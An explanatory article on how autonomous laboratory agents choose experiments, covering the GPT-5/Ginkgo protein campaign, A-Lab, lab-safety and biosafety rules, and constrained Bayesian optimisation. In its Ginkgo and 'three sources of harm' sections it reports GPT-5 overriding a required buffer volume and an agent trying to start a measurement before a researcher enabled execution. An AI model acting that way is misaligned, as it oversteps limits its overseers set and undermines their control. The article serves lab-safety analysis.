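# How an autonomous laboratory agent should choose which experiments it may run

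## What a self-driving laboratory is and what its agent decides

In a self-driving laboratory, software uses earlier results to choose experiments, and automated equipment runs them. Chemists use such laboratories to search for catalysts and battery materials, and biologists use them to engineer proteins or screen drugs. The software is often a statistical search algorithm. Increasingly it is an agent, which is a language-model system that plans and acts using software tools and, in this case, laboratory equipment. Either way, the person who used to decide on each experiment may no longer see it before it runs. People therefore have to decide beforehand which experiments the software may run on its own, and that decision depends on what the software chooses.

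These laboratories follow the design-make-test-analyse cycle. Researchers design an experiment, make the samples, test them with instruments and analyse the measurements to inform the next design. Robots took over much of the making and testing first. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, place the remaining difficulty between analysis and design, where somebody has to interpret the results in the light of earlier ones and choose what to make or measure next. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, divides the cycle into smaller steps. The software represents what is known so far, selects an experiment and translates it into a protocol, which sets out the ordered steps, materials and settings. Robots execute the protocol, the software analyses the data and updates its model, and the cycle repeats. A campaign is a series of experiments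 run towards one goal under one set of limits.

### From fixed steps to chosen steps

An automated system carries out steps that somebody fixed in advance, while an autonomous system chooses the steps itself. The Chemputer, a robotic chemistry platform, is automated. *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system* (2019) describes how its developers broke the instructions that chemists write in papers into discrete operations, expressed them in a programming language and had the robot make three known drugs. A safety reviewer can read a fixed procedure once, before its first run, and the review remains valid for later runs as long as the equipment works properly. For an autonomous system, the reviewer has no complete list of experiments to read in advance.

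Adam, a robot built a decade earlier to study yeast, did choose its own experiments. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, gave it a logical model of yeast metabolism and the task of finding which genes encode certain enzymes that yeast seems to have but that nobody had matched to a gene. Adam generated hypotheses, picked mutant strains and nutrients to test them, grew the cultures and interpreted the growth curves. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found statistical support for 12 that had no previous evidence. Its options were limited, though. It could add up to four nutrients from a choice of six, and people had designed the growth media and conditions, according to a University of Cambridge account of the project. Little that Adam could select was likely to hurt anyone, but its builders still advised keeping a technician nearby.

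Language models widened the range of decisions an agent could make. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system built around OpenAI's GPT-4 that could search the web, run code, read equipment manuals and send programs to a liquid-handling robot. The team supplied stock solutions and asked for two well-known coupling reactions. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. When the program used a wrong command name for the heater-shaker, Coscientist consulted the manual, corrected the program and ran it, and both products formed. People carried plates between instruments, but "no human decision-making was involved". The repair was useful here, but it also means that an error message in such a system starts another attempt, where in older automation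 it would usually have ended the run.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. For each target compound, a model trained on published syntheses proposes up to five recipes, and another model proposes the temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them and measure the product by X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. If the target makes up half the product or less, an algorithm uses the reactions seen so far to propose new recipes, until the target forms most of the product or the recipes run out. The team set the outer limit on what the lab could try. Because the robots handle samples in open air, it admitted only targets that it predicted would not react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water.

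The original paper reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Outside researchers then questioned both the novelty and the identifications. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound that had been in the training data and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. The paper now reports 36 successes from 57 targets, which is still a respectable record for automated reading of diffraction patterns. In a closed loop, however, the software's reading of one result decides the next experiment, so a misreading also affects what the laboratory runs next.

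### Levels of autonomy

Several groups have drawn up scales of laboratory autonomy, mostly modelled on those for self-driving cars. King's scale has six levels and lists what people still do at each one.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | Frame the question, design the experiments, draw the conclusions |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
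| 2 | Several linked tasks; may propose experiments | Select, approve and intervene repeatedly |
| 3 | Selects and runs experiments within a predefined question and experimental space | Set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
| 4 | Forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and creates new methods | Need not intervene in the discovery process |

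A system's autonomy level depends on the scale used. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, put Adam and A-Lab at level four of five. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) uses A-Lab as its example of level five, full autonomy. On King's definitions, A-Lab looks more like a three, since people supplied the targets, the starting powders and the equipment. A safety officer therefore learns little from "level 4" alone, and needs to know which actions the system can take and who set their limits.

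A high level of autonomy is not always the goal. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* treats full autonomy as an unacceptable operational risk at national facilities shared by many research groups, because a failure at an experimental station is expensive and the users' experiments differ so much. King separates autonomy from capability because a laboratory may keep a very capable system under close supervision. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) does not give its top grade to a system that only writes a plan. The system must also have authority to act, receive feedback, recover from errors and work within constraints.

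### One loop in full: GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that runs a robotic laboratory over the internet, reported a campaign in which the language model GPT-5 designed the experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the campaign in enough detail to follow each stage.

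People set the goal of producing a test protein as cheaply as possible. The method was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein without growing living cells. The laboratory mixes the protein-making machinery from broken-open bacteria with DNA, salts, an energy supply and other ingredients. The protein glows green, so a plate reader can measure the yield. The cost to beat was $698 per gram, from a recent academic study.

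GPT-5 then designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 different mixtures, plus standards and controls. For the first round, GPT-5 had no example reactions or earlier results, so it worked from what it had learned in training.

Before a plate could run, its design had to pass a format check, which Ginkgo's engineers wrote with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. The check tested whether the layout was correct, each mixture had its copies and controls, each reagent was in the inventory and each volume was in the permitted range. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. In the early rounds, it also tried ranking the designs that passed, using scores from another language model prompted to act as a principal investigator. Those scores showed no obvious relation to how well the mixtures performed.

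Ginkgo's software turned the selected designs into robot instructions. Robotic arms and a transport track moved the plates between carts that each held one instrument. The instruments dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates (usually for 20 hours at 30 °C) and read the fluorescence. Custom code sent the protein yields back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a notebook entry with its hypotheses and designed the next plates. From the fourth round on, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, records of liquid-handling errors and the academic study whose results it was trying to beat.

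The six rounds that Smith and colleagues analyse used 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures. The whole project used more than 580 plates and about 36,000 mixtures in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also gives these totals. The best mixture cost $422 per gram, a 40% reduction, and yielded 27% more protein per litre than the benchmark.

GPT-5 was not solely responsible for that 40%. Between rounds, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA template and the bacterial extract, and the largest jump in performance came after those improvements and the new tools were introduced together. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes. When the team tried one of the leading mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared in quantities visible on a standard gel. OpenAI lists the reliance on a single protein among the study's limitations.

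People also wrote every robot protocol and the format check, prepared and loaded the reagents, reformulated stock solutions that dispensed badly, and monitored the equipment remotely. Smith and colleagues chose not to let GPT-5 write robot protocols, so that its designs stayed within what the laboratory could already run. They also supplied the DNA, so GPT-5 chose what to mix with it but not which protein to make.

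Two flawed plates still reached the robots, which is a low rate out of 480, and neither did any harm. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a base buffer to make room for more reagents, which pushed the wells above their 20-microlitre limit. In the other, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand in a unit conversion, so the wells contained only two sugars. Smith and colleagues say they discovered both flaws after the plates had run. But in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, OpenAI's Joy Jiao describes what seems to be the overfilled plate as a design with a negative amount of water, and in that account the technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway, at a slightly larger volume. The check tested whether the robots could execute a design, so it could pass a plate containing only two sugars.

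### Six choices and their risks

A laboratory can decide separately whether its agent chooses the materials, amounts, conditions, order, number of repeats and stopping point. Ginkgo let GPT-5 choose materials from a list and amounts within a range. People fixed the incubation, the sequence of robot steps, the number of repeats and the target number of plates per round.

The choice of materials determines which hazards are present in the laboratory. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional reagents, and staff bought the ones they could find for sale. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not commercially available, so they never entered the campaign. Purchasing therefore limited which of the agent's proposed materials could be used, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

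How bad a mistake can get depends on the amount of material involved. Overfilling a 20-microlitre well spoils a measurement, while overfilling a reactor by the same proportion can cause a spill. Heat is a bigger problem than spills, because a large vessel loses heat more slowly for its volume than a small one, so a reaction that barely warms a well can boil in a flask.

Conditions such as temperature and time can make an otherwise acceptable mixture dangerous. In A-Lab's attempts to make one compound, phosphate ingredients evaporated in the furnace and ruined every sample. If the evaporating ingredient had been toxic, the same temperature could have exposed staff to it.

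The order of steps is easy to overlook, but it can make one protocol more dangerous than another with the same ingredients, quantities and temperatures. Chemistry students learn to add acid to water because water poured into concentrated acid can boil and spatter.

One Ginkgo plate held about 6 millilitres of reaction mixture, and 480 plates held about 3 litres. A limit on each experiment does not cap the total across repeats, which may matter for waste, storage or the amount of product someone accumulates.

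A-Lab's stopping rule depends on yield and the supply of recipes. A rule like this won't end a run because of an unusual smell, so people have to write a separate stopping condition for danger. Stopping can also be dangerous if the reaction in progress needs stirring or cooling.

### Three sources of harm

Accidents are the most familiar source of risk. Wu and colleagues list ordinary faults of robotic laboratories, such as misaligned arms and software malfunctions, that can lead to unintended robot motion, spills and damaged equipment. An agent can also give wrong instructions. King points out that a false command to a laboratory can break equipment or create a hazard, whereas a false sentence is merely undesirable. Protection against all of this is called operational safety.

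Misuse is the deliberate use of a laboratory to make or study something harmful, and it can happen even when the equipment works flawlessly. Much of the relevant skill is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. OpenAI acknowledged this about the Ginkgo campaign, saying that a model that can improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity.

An agent can also exceed its instructions when its user means well and the hardware works. GPT-5's buffer override is a small example. Smith and colleagues count it as a hallucination, which may be right, but the model's goal conflicted with a fixed requirement, and the model broke the requirement. In the study by Liu and colleagues, software blocked an agent that tried to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled execution.

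A check built for one of these sources can miss the others because it examines different facts. An interlock is a device or circuit that blocks an unsafe action whatever command the software sends. One that cuts a furnace's power above a set temperature prevents overheating, but it doesn't detect what is in the furnace or whether anyone asked for the experiment. A misuse screen that compares the intended product with classes of toxin or pathogen will pass a harmless dye, even when the protocol for making the dye would start a fire. A rule that a researcher must approve each run stops an agent from starting early, but it offers no protection when the researcher has a harmful purpose, and not much when an honest researcher overlooks the hazard. Ginkgo's format check, as Smith and colleagues describe it, examined layout, stock and volumes. Misuse inside the loop was limited because people had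 chosen the protein and controlled the reagent list.

### Refusal and escalation

When an experiment is doubtful, the agent can refuse to plan or run it, or it can escalate by pausing and handing the decision to a responsible person. Rejection of a design for failing a format check is neither refusal nor escalation, because a separate program rejects the design regardless of the agent's judgment.

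A-Lab has a simple way to escalate physical faults to a person. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots halt and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert. The student can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes escalating automatically in more cases, whenever operations approach the edge of their permitted domain or the situation is new. Escalation suits accidents and unfamiliar results, where a person may know something the agent does not. The person may also decide to carry on, as Ginkgo's technicians did in Jiao's account.

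When a user makes a harmful request, asking that same user whether to proceed achieves nothing, so the agent has to refuse or contact somebody else with authority over the laboratory. An agent that doesn't recognise that it has overstepped its instructions will do neither. After the overfilled plate, the Ginkgo team changed the validation program, which is outside the model, to keep the same error from recurring.

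## How laboratories already decide which experiments need permission

Laboratories already have rules about which experiments need permission, and self-driving laboratories inherit them. In American chemistry laboratories, the employer decides, and federal law requires the employer to put the decision in writing. In biology, committees and government agencies decide, mostly based on the organism and what the researcher plans to do with it.

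### Chemistry: the employer writes the list

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers whose laboratories use hazardous chemicals to write and follow a chemical hygiene plan (29 CFR 1910.1450). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the plan must cover operating procedures, ways of limiting exposure, fume hood upkeep and staff training. It must also state which operations need prior approval from the employer or someone the employer designates.

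OSHA's laboratory standard does not specify which operations need permission. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, gives work with a potentially explosive chemical as an example. An employer might add reactions above a certain volume, or unattended overnight heating. Two laboratories can therefore comply with the standard while one requires permission for work that the other treats as routine. The employer must appoint a chemical hygiene officer, who is qualified by training or experience to advise on the chemical hygiene plan, and review the plan at least once a year.

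This standard defines a hazardous chemical as one that threatens health or can suffocate people. The risk of an explosion gets less attention, and the US Chemical Safety Board criticised that gap after a 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University in which a graduate student lost three fingers. The student's supervisors had set a sensible limit of 100 milligrams for the energetic compound, but only by word of mouth, and nobody checked that the students kept to it. The students had made about 10 grams. A self-driving laboratory could enforce such a limit more reliably, since a program can compare the planned amount with a written limit before every run.

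### Hazard analysis of an overnight reaction

Somebody has to work out what could go wrong with an operation before deciding whether it needs approval. Suppose a chemist wants to boil a flammable solvent in a flask overnight. A heater sits under the flask, a magnetic bar stirs the liquid, and a water-cooled condenser on top turns the vapour back into liquid.

In a what-if review, the chemist and a few colleagues ask what would happen if something went wrong with this set-up. If the cooling water stopped, vapour would escape into the room and could ignite. If the power failed overnight and then came back, the heater might restart without the stirrer. For each problem, they note what protection exists and what they should add. The method is quick, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right question.

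A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, makes the questioning more systematic. The British company ICI developed the method for chemical plants in the 1960s. The team states how each part of the process should behave, then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity. Part of the result for the flask might look like this.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
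|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling water | A hose slips off | Flammable vapour escapes | A flow sensor cuts power to the heater |
| More heat | The temperature probe falls out of the flask | The controller keeps heating | A separate cut-off with its own probe |
| Less stirring | The magnetic bar stalls | The liquid heats unevenly and may boil over | A stirring sensor cuts power to the heater |
| More time | The chemist arrives late | The flask slowly boils dry | A timer ends the heating |

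The answers apply only to this solvent in this flask. A solvent with a lower boiling point might overwhelm the condenser, and twice the volume would feed a larger fire. If an agent may choose the solvent and the volume, the team has to analyse the worst combination it could choose, which may be one no chemist would have tried. HAZOP also treats any departure from the intended process as a fault, but a search algorithm is designed to vary each experiment from the last. The team therefore has to define the intended process as a range before it can identify deviations.

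### Biology: containment levels and committees

Biologists sort their work by the containment it needs. Each of the four biosafety levels sets requirements for building design, equipment, protective clothing and working practices. At level 1, people handle organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, often on an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that could put droplets into the air. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and its rooms draw air inwards. At level 4, staff handle dangerous agents that often have no vaccine or treatment, and they work in sealed suits or through sealed cabinets.

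A separate scale, also numbered one to four, sorts organisms into risk groups by the harm they do to people. An organism's risk group often matches the containment level it needs, but not always. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, tells investigators to assess each experiment individually, because sharp instruments, airborne droplets or large culture volumes can raise the risk from the same organism. An agent might therefore change the containment an experiment needs just by changing the mixing speed.

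Institutions have an institutional biosafety committee if they do NIH-supported work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that people have joined together or made. The committee includes scientists who can judge the risks and at least two people from outside the institution, who represent the surrounding community. It follows the NIH Guidelines for this work, under which the permission needed depends on the experiment. Middle Tennessee State University, or MTSU (2026), summarises the tiers for its researchers, and MTSU's *Experiments that are Exempt under NIH Guidelines* (2026) adds the last one.

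| Section | Permission needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | NIH Director and committee, before the start | Giving microbes a drug-resistance trait they are not known to acquire naturally |
| III-B | NIH's science policy office and committee, before the start | Making DNA that carries genes for extremely potent toxins |
| III-C | Committee, before the start | Transferring such DNA or RNA into human participants |
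| III-D | Committee, before the start | Using disease-causing organisms as hosts for engineered DNA |
| III-E | None in advance; the researcher notifies the committee on starting | Creating genetically altered rodents that need only level 1 containment |
| III-F | Exempt | Synthetic DNA that cannot replicate, enter a genome or produce a highly potent toxin |

The notice-at-start tier lets work proceed while the committee reviews it, which might suit a fast laboratory. This is acceptable only because a committee that objects a few weeks later can still stop the work before much harm is likely. A self-driving laboratory may have finished the whole campaign of experiments by then.

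Whether a laboratory must follow these rules depends mainly on its funding. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the Guidelines cover all such research at any organisation that receives NIH support for any of it, including projects with other funders. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes no overarching federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties. Apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls certain listed pathogens and toxins, federal rules generally do not cover privately funded research. A start-up with a robotic laboratory and no federal money may therefore run an experiment that an NIH-funded university would have to submit to its biosafety committee. The start-up's DNA supplier may still screen the order for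 misuse, but this screening does not assess the laboratory's containment.

Great Britain regulates by statute, so a private company has the same duties as a university. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 sort projects into four classes by risk. The laboratory assesses the risk, takes advice from a genetic modification safety committee and notifies the Health and Safety Executive before it first uses a site for such work. After that, class 1 projects, which carry the lowest risk, need no further notification. Each class 2 project needs its own notification, and projects in classes 3 and 4 cannot start without official consent. The regulations allow up to 90 days for the consent decision, or 45 if the site already has consent for similar work.

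### American rules in late 2026

NIH is replacing its Guidelines. It published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the existing tiers still apply in December 2026.

The draft would extend oversight from engineered DNA and RNA to biohazards generally, including natural pathogens and toxins, but would no longer cover genetically modified plants. It has three tiers. NIH and the committee would both approve the riskiest work, the committee alone would approve a middle group, and one or more committee members could approve the rest on its behalf. The current Guidelines do not permit this delegated review (NIH, 2026, table of changes). Delegated review would cover minor amendments and several kinds of low-risk research, such as work with well-characterised cell lines. It may be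 the most useful change for a self-driving laboratory, because a single reviewer can answer much sooner than a committee.

AI agents could also move some work into the strictest tier. The draft's definition of a novel biological agent or organism mentions organisms made with synthetic biology and artificial intelligence together. If the standard biosafety manual has no risk group or minimum containment level for such an organism, NIH would have to set the containment level before the committee could approve the work.

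Separate rules cover the most dangerous biology. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that is likely to make a biological agent more harmful in one of several listed ways, such as by helping it spread, and whose result could seriously damage society. Research that might have such a result can receive federal money only after an independent federal panel reviews it. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue implementation guidance. NIH says on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that work already identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research stays paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

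Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) describes a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. Software can easily check an organism's name against a list, but the new test for "potential" requires judging whether scientists with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. Human reviewers may struggle with this too. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

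The policy also distinguishes designing biological agents from making them. Purely computational research, including the design of new agents, is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. In an ordinary project, months of ordering materials and applying for approval may separate the two stages, but in a self-driving laboratory the same software may handle both and can turn a design into a robot's instructions within minutes.

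### Self-driving laboratories today

Self-driving laboratories reduce risk largely by attempting little that is dangerous. Canty, Bennett and colleagues say in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that current demonstrations are either held back by their hardware and software or deployed conservatively to limit risk. A-Lab's restriction to targets that should be stable in air fits that description, as does Ginkgo's decision to keep GPT-5 away from the robot protocols.

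Canty and colleagues also think it is unclear whether central facilities or small laboratories suit existing regulation better. A central facility that serves many research groups may be easier to certify, but it needs more certificates, and stricter ones, because its users do such varied work. A small laboratory needs only the certificates for its own work, but it may be unable to afford the required ventilation or containment.

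There is little information about accidents in autonomous laboratories. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), by Leong and colleagues, compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous technologies, and warns of potential accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (2024), by Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, reports that specialists who met in Denver identified comprehensive safety protocols as one of the field's critical needs. Both papers present assessments by people who know the equipment rather than counts of accidents.

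The public record contains mostly anecdotes, such as A-Lab's jammed racks and night-time spills. Ginkgo's two flawed plates come closer to a rate, but they involved harmless ingredients in a single laboratory, so a safety officer cannot use them to estimate how often an agent would make a dangerous mistake with flammable solvents. Published papers also tend to describe campaigns that worked, and a team that gave up after a fire might never write one.

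Official reports would leave out many informative cases. Under the current Guidelines, institutions report significant problems, violations and research-related accidents or illnesses to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Those categories don't cover an overfilled plate of harmless protein mixture or a dangerous proposal that a validation program blocks, although a safety researcher would want to know how often such proposals are blocked.

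NIH's draft would create a national centre to collect confidential, voluntary reports of near misses in biology. NIH promises not to use a report for enforcement or funding decisions if the incident caused no environmental release or laboratory-acquired infection. That promise might persuade laboratories to report. Chemists would still learn little about fires from the centre, since it would cover biosafety.

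### Where the rules assume a trained person

OSHA issued its laboratory standard, *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, in 1990, and the last amendment listed is from 2012. The standard defines laboratory scale in terms of containers that one person can handle easily and safely. Employees learn to detect a chemical release partly by its appearance or smell, which a robot will miss without the right sensor.

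The standard also exempts laboratory uses that cannot expose any employee, such as the use of pregnancy-test kits. A sealed robotic laboratory would rarely qualify, because somebody has to load the reagents, clear the waste and repair the machines. Canty and colleagues note that published claims of "no human intervention" often leave out restocking and maintenance. Employers must also train staff before assigning them to work with new kinds of exposure. If an agent switches reagents overnight, a technician may face a new exposure in the morning without any new assignment.

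In biology, responsibility falls on the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. The University of South Carolina's *Principal Investigator Responsibilities* quotes the Guidelines, which make this person responsible for full compliance. The investigator may not start or modify research that needs the committee's approval until the committee has given it. An agent cannot take over that responsibility. If it changes a covered experiment overnight without approval, the investigator has broken the rule, even if they were not there. The duty also applies when the work is sent to a remote robotic laboratory, because the Guidelines cover research that an institution sponsors as well as research on its premises.

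The word "modify" is harder to apply to an autonomous agent's experiments. NIH's draft would require investigators to recognise any change that could affect the original biosafety assessment and submit it for approval. That is manageable when a trained person makes a few changes a year and knows which ones matter, but GPT-5 designed tens of thousands of mixtures for Ginkgo. No committee could review every new mixture as a changed protocol, yet if none counted as a change, an approval could come to cover work the committee never considered. The sensible course is to approve a stated range of materials and conditions, but someone must first assess the whole range, including combinations nobody expects the agent to choose.

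Committee review is also slow compared with automated experiments. Many biosafety committees meet about once a month. The federal panel for potential gain-of-function research should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an expedited review. A biological campaign as short as A-Lab's 17 days could begin and end between two meetings. Ginkgo's campaign ran slowly enough that a monthly committee could almost have reviewed each round. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a growing mismatch between how long people need to make decisions and how fast modern instruments work. They recommend more automation with continued human oversight, but this leaves open the question of which decisions can wait for a person.

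Under the July policy, investigators must evaluate their research continuously. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. These duties depend on a person following the results closely. In a closed loop, the next experiment may start before anybody has read the last result, so the laboratory needs an automatic pause for worrying results.

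### Accidents, misuse and where to put the effort

Most discussion of AI and biology has concerned deliberate misuse. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, written by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman for the AI policy research organisation GovAI in August 2026, argues for more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents have a long, well-documented history. AI lets more people attempt advanced biology and do more of it, so there may be more accidents even if each experiment becomes no riskier. Some newcomers will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but have no biosafety staff.

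Misuse is rarer than accidents but can do far more damage, and Sudarshan and Hersman accept that it often does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 accidents a year each cause one unit of harm, while a deliberate attack has a 1% chance each year of causing 100,000 units. The accidents cause 100 units a year and the attack an expected 1,000, so frequency alone is a poor guide to priorities. Nobody has good figures for either risk, and the risk from attacks is much harder to estimate.

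Severity does not neatly separate accidents from misuse. In 1979, anthrax accidentally escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk that was part of a weapons programme, killing at least 66 people. Some precautions also reduce both risks. Tracking dangerous materials, for example, makes them harder to steal and lowers the chance that an untrained person handles them. GovAI therefore treats biosafety as a foundation for defences against misuse, not a replacement for them.

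Two of GovAI's priorities directly concern self-driving laboratories. It wants a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses, which would begin to fill the gap in the accident data. It also wants physical containment standards for these laboratories, with stop conditions that halt an experiment for review. Stop conditions would help most with accidents and unexpected results, since someone misusing the laboratory may want the result that triggers the stop.

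## Keeping unsafe conditions out of the search for the next experiment

A stop condition takes effect after an experiment starts. A laboratory can also act earlier by restricting which experiments its search algorithm may choose. This is fairly easy when people already know which conditions are unsafe, and much harder when the software has to identify them by experiment.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses

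*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation has become the usual search method for many reaction-tuning problems in chemistry. The laboratory first runs a few experiments. The software then fits a statistical model, commonly a Gaussian process, which predicts a result, μ, for every untested candidate and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, σ. The uncertainty is small near conditions the laboratory has already tested and grows further away. An acquisition function combines μ and σ into one score. The laboratory runs the candidate with the best score, the software refits the model with the new result, and the cycle repeats until the result is good enough or the budget runs out.

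A common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far. Suppose the best yield so far is 62%. The model predicts 60% for one candidate, give or take 2 points, and 55% for another, give or take 15. The first is unlikely to beat 62% by much, so its expected improvement is only about 0.2 points. The second has a lower predicted yield but could turn out far better. Its expected improvement is about 3 points, so the laboratory runs it.

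*Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers* (2025) describes a real campaign that used this score. The laboratory mixed salts into a polymer solution so that the polymer would separate from the water at 25 °C. The first mixture the algorithm chose separated at 24.17 °C and the second at 24.93 °C, which is within measurement error of the target.

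The search is quick partly because it favours candidates for which the model's predictions are uncertain. This is a problem when those candidates could be hazardous, because a high score can simply mean that nobody has tried anything similar.

### Limits known in advance

People can write down some limits, called known constraints, before the campaign starts. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022) give everyday examples in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*. Two liquids must fit in the container that holds them. A reaction in water can go up to 100 °C, but one in tetrahydrofuran should stay below 66 °C, the solvent's boiling point. Most optimisation software of the time assumed that every combination of settings was available, so a temperature range of 10 to 100 °C would have applied to both solvents.

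Their software accepts a short function, written by the chemist, that labels any combination of settings as feasible or infeasible. It draws candidates at random and discards the infeasible ones. It then adjusts the rest step by step to improve their scores, and stops adjusting a candidate when the next step would break a limit. The software therefore never selects an infeasible experiment, however good its predicted yield.

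The team tested this on a simulated synthesis of a solar-cell material. Each of two pumps could deliver up to 200 microlitres a minute, but the combined flow had to stay between 10 and 310, and neither flow could be more than twice the other. Limiting each pump separately would have allowed a combined flow of 400. In the simulations, the software stayed within all the flow limits. In a second test, on molecules for batteries, a constraint removed candidates that another program rated as hard to make, which cut the list from 1,408 to 959.

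All of these are hard constraints. A soft constraint only lowers the score of a doubtful region, so the search can still go there if the predicted results are good enough. That is acceptable for a chemist's hunch that some catalyst will perform badly, but not for a pressure limit.

A laboratory that sets a hard limit should expect to run experiments right up against it. In every real-world benchmark that *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* analyses, the best design lay on the boundary between feasible and infeasible. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) points out that when safety means staying below a threshold, as with a drug dose, maximising moves the search towards that threshold. A chemist who enters 66 °C as the limit may well get experiments at 66 °C, and a heater that overshoots by two degrees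 will then boil the solvent. The limit in the software therefore needs a margin for equipment error.

### Limits learned from failures

Other limits become known only when an experiment fails. For example, a chemist may not know which molecules in a list can be made until somebody tries. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of learning such unknown constraints during a campaign. It uses one model to predict the result, as before, and a second to estimate the probability that a candidate is feasible, based on past successes and failures.

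The software can combine the two models by multiplying the expected gain by the probability of feasibility, or it can require a minimum probability and rank the remaining candidates by expected gain. In an invented example where "feasible" means "safe", candidate A has an expected gain of 0.30 and a 0.60 probability of being safe, while candidate B has an expected gain of 0.20 and a 0.95 probability.

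| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| Gain × probability | 0.18 | 0.19 | B |
| Gain × probability, with probability capped at 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | A |
| Probability of at least 0.99 required | Excluded | Excluded | Neither |

Multiplying gain by the probability of safety picks the safer candidate here, but only by a small margin. If A's gain rose to 0.35, its product would be 0.21 and the laboratory would run an experiment with a 40% chance of being unsafe. With multiplication, a large enough gain can outweigh any risk short of certainty. Requiring a 0.99 probability of safety prevents this by excluding every candidate below that threshold, whatever its gain. When no candidates remain, the laboratory needs a rule for what to do next, such as escalating to a person or running a safer experiment that would tell it more about A and B.

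The capped rule is the version of multiplication that Anubis normally uses. It treats all candidates with a probability of success of 0.5 or more as equally acceptable, which keeps the search from getting stuck in regions where success is nearly certain. That is sensible if a failure only wastes an afternoon. Anubis explicitly assumes that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", and anyone who uses its methods for hazards has to drop that assumption.

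How well a required probability screens out failures also depends on the model that estimates it. The Anubis paper replayed a published computational search for solar-cell materials, in which only 111 of 1,276 compositions were stable. When the search ignored the feasibility estimates, 87% of its tests were on unstable compositions. Requiring an estimated probability of stability of at least 0.5 reduced that to 75%, but requiring 0.8 reduced it only to 79%. Stable compositions were rare and the model had little data at first, so requiring an estimated 80% chance of success produced a success rate far below 80%.

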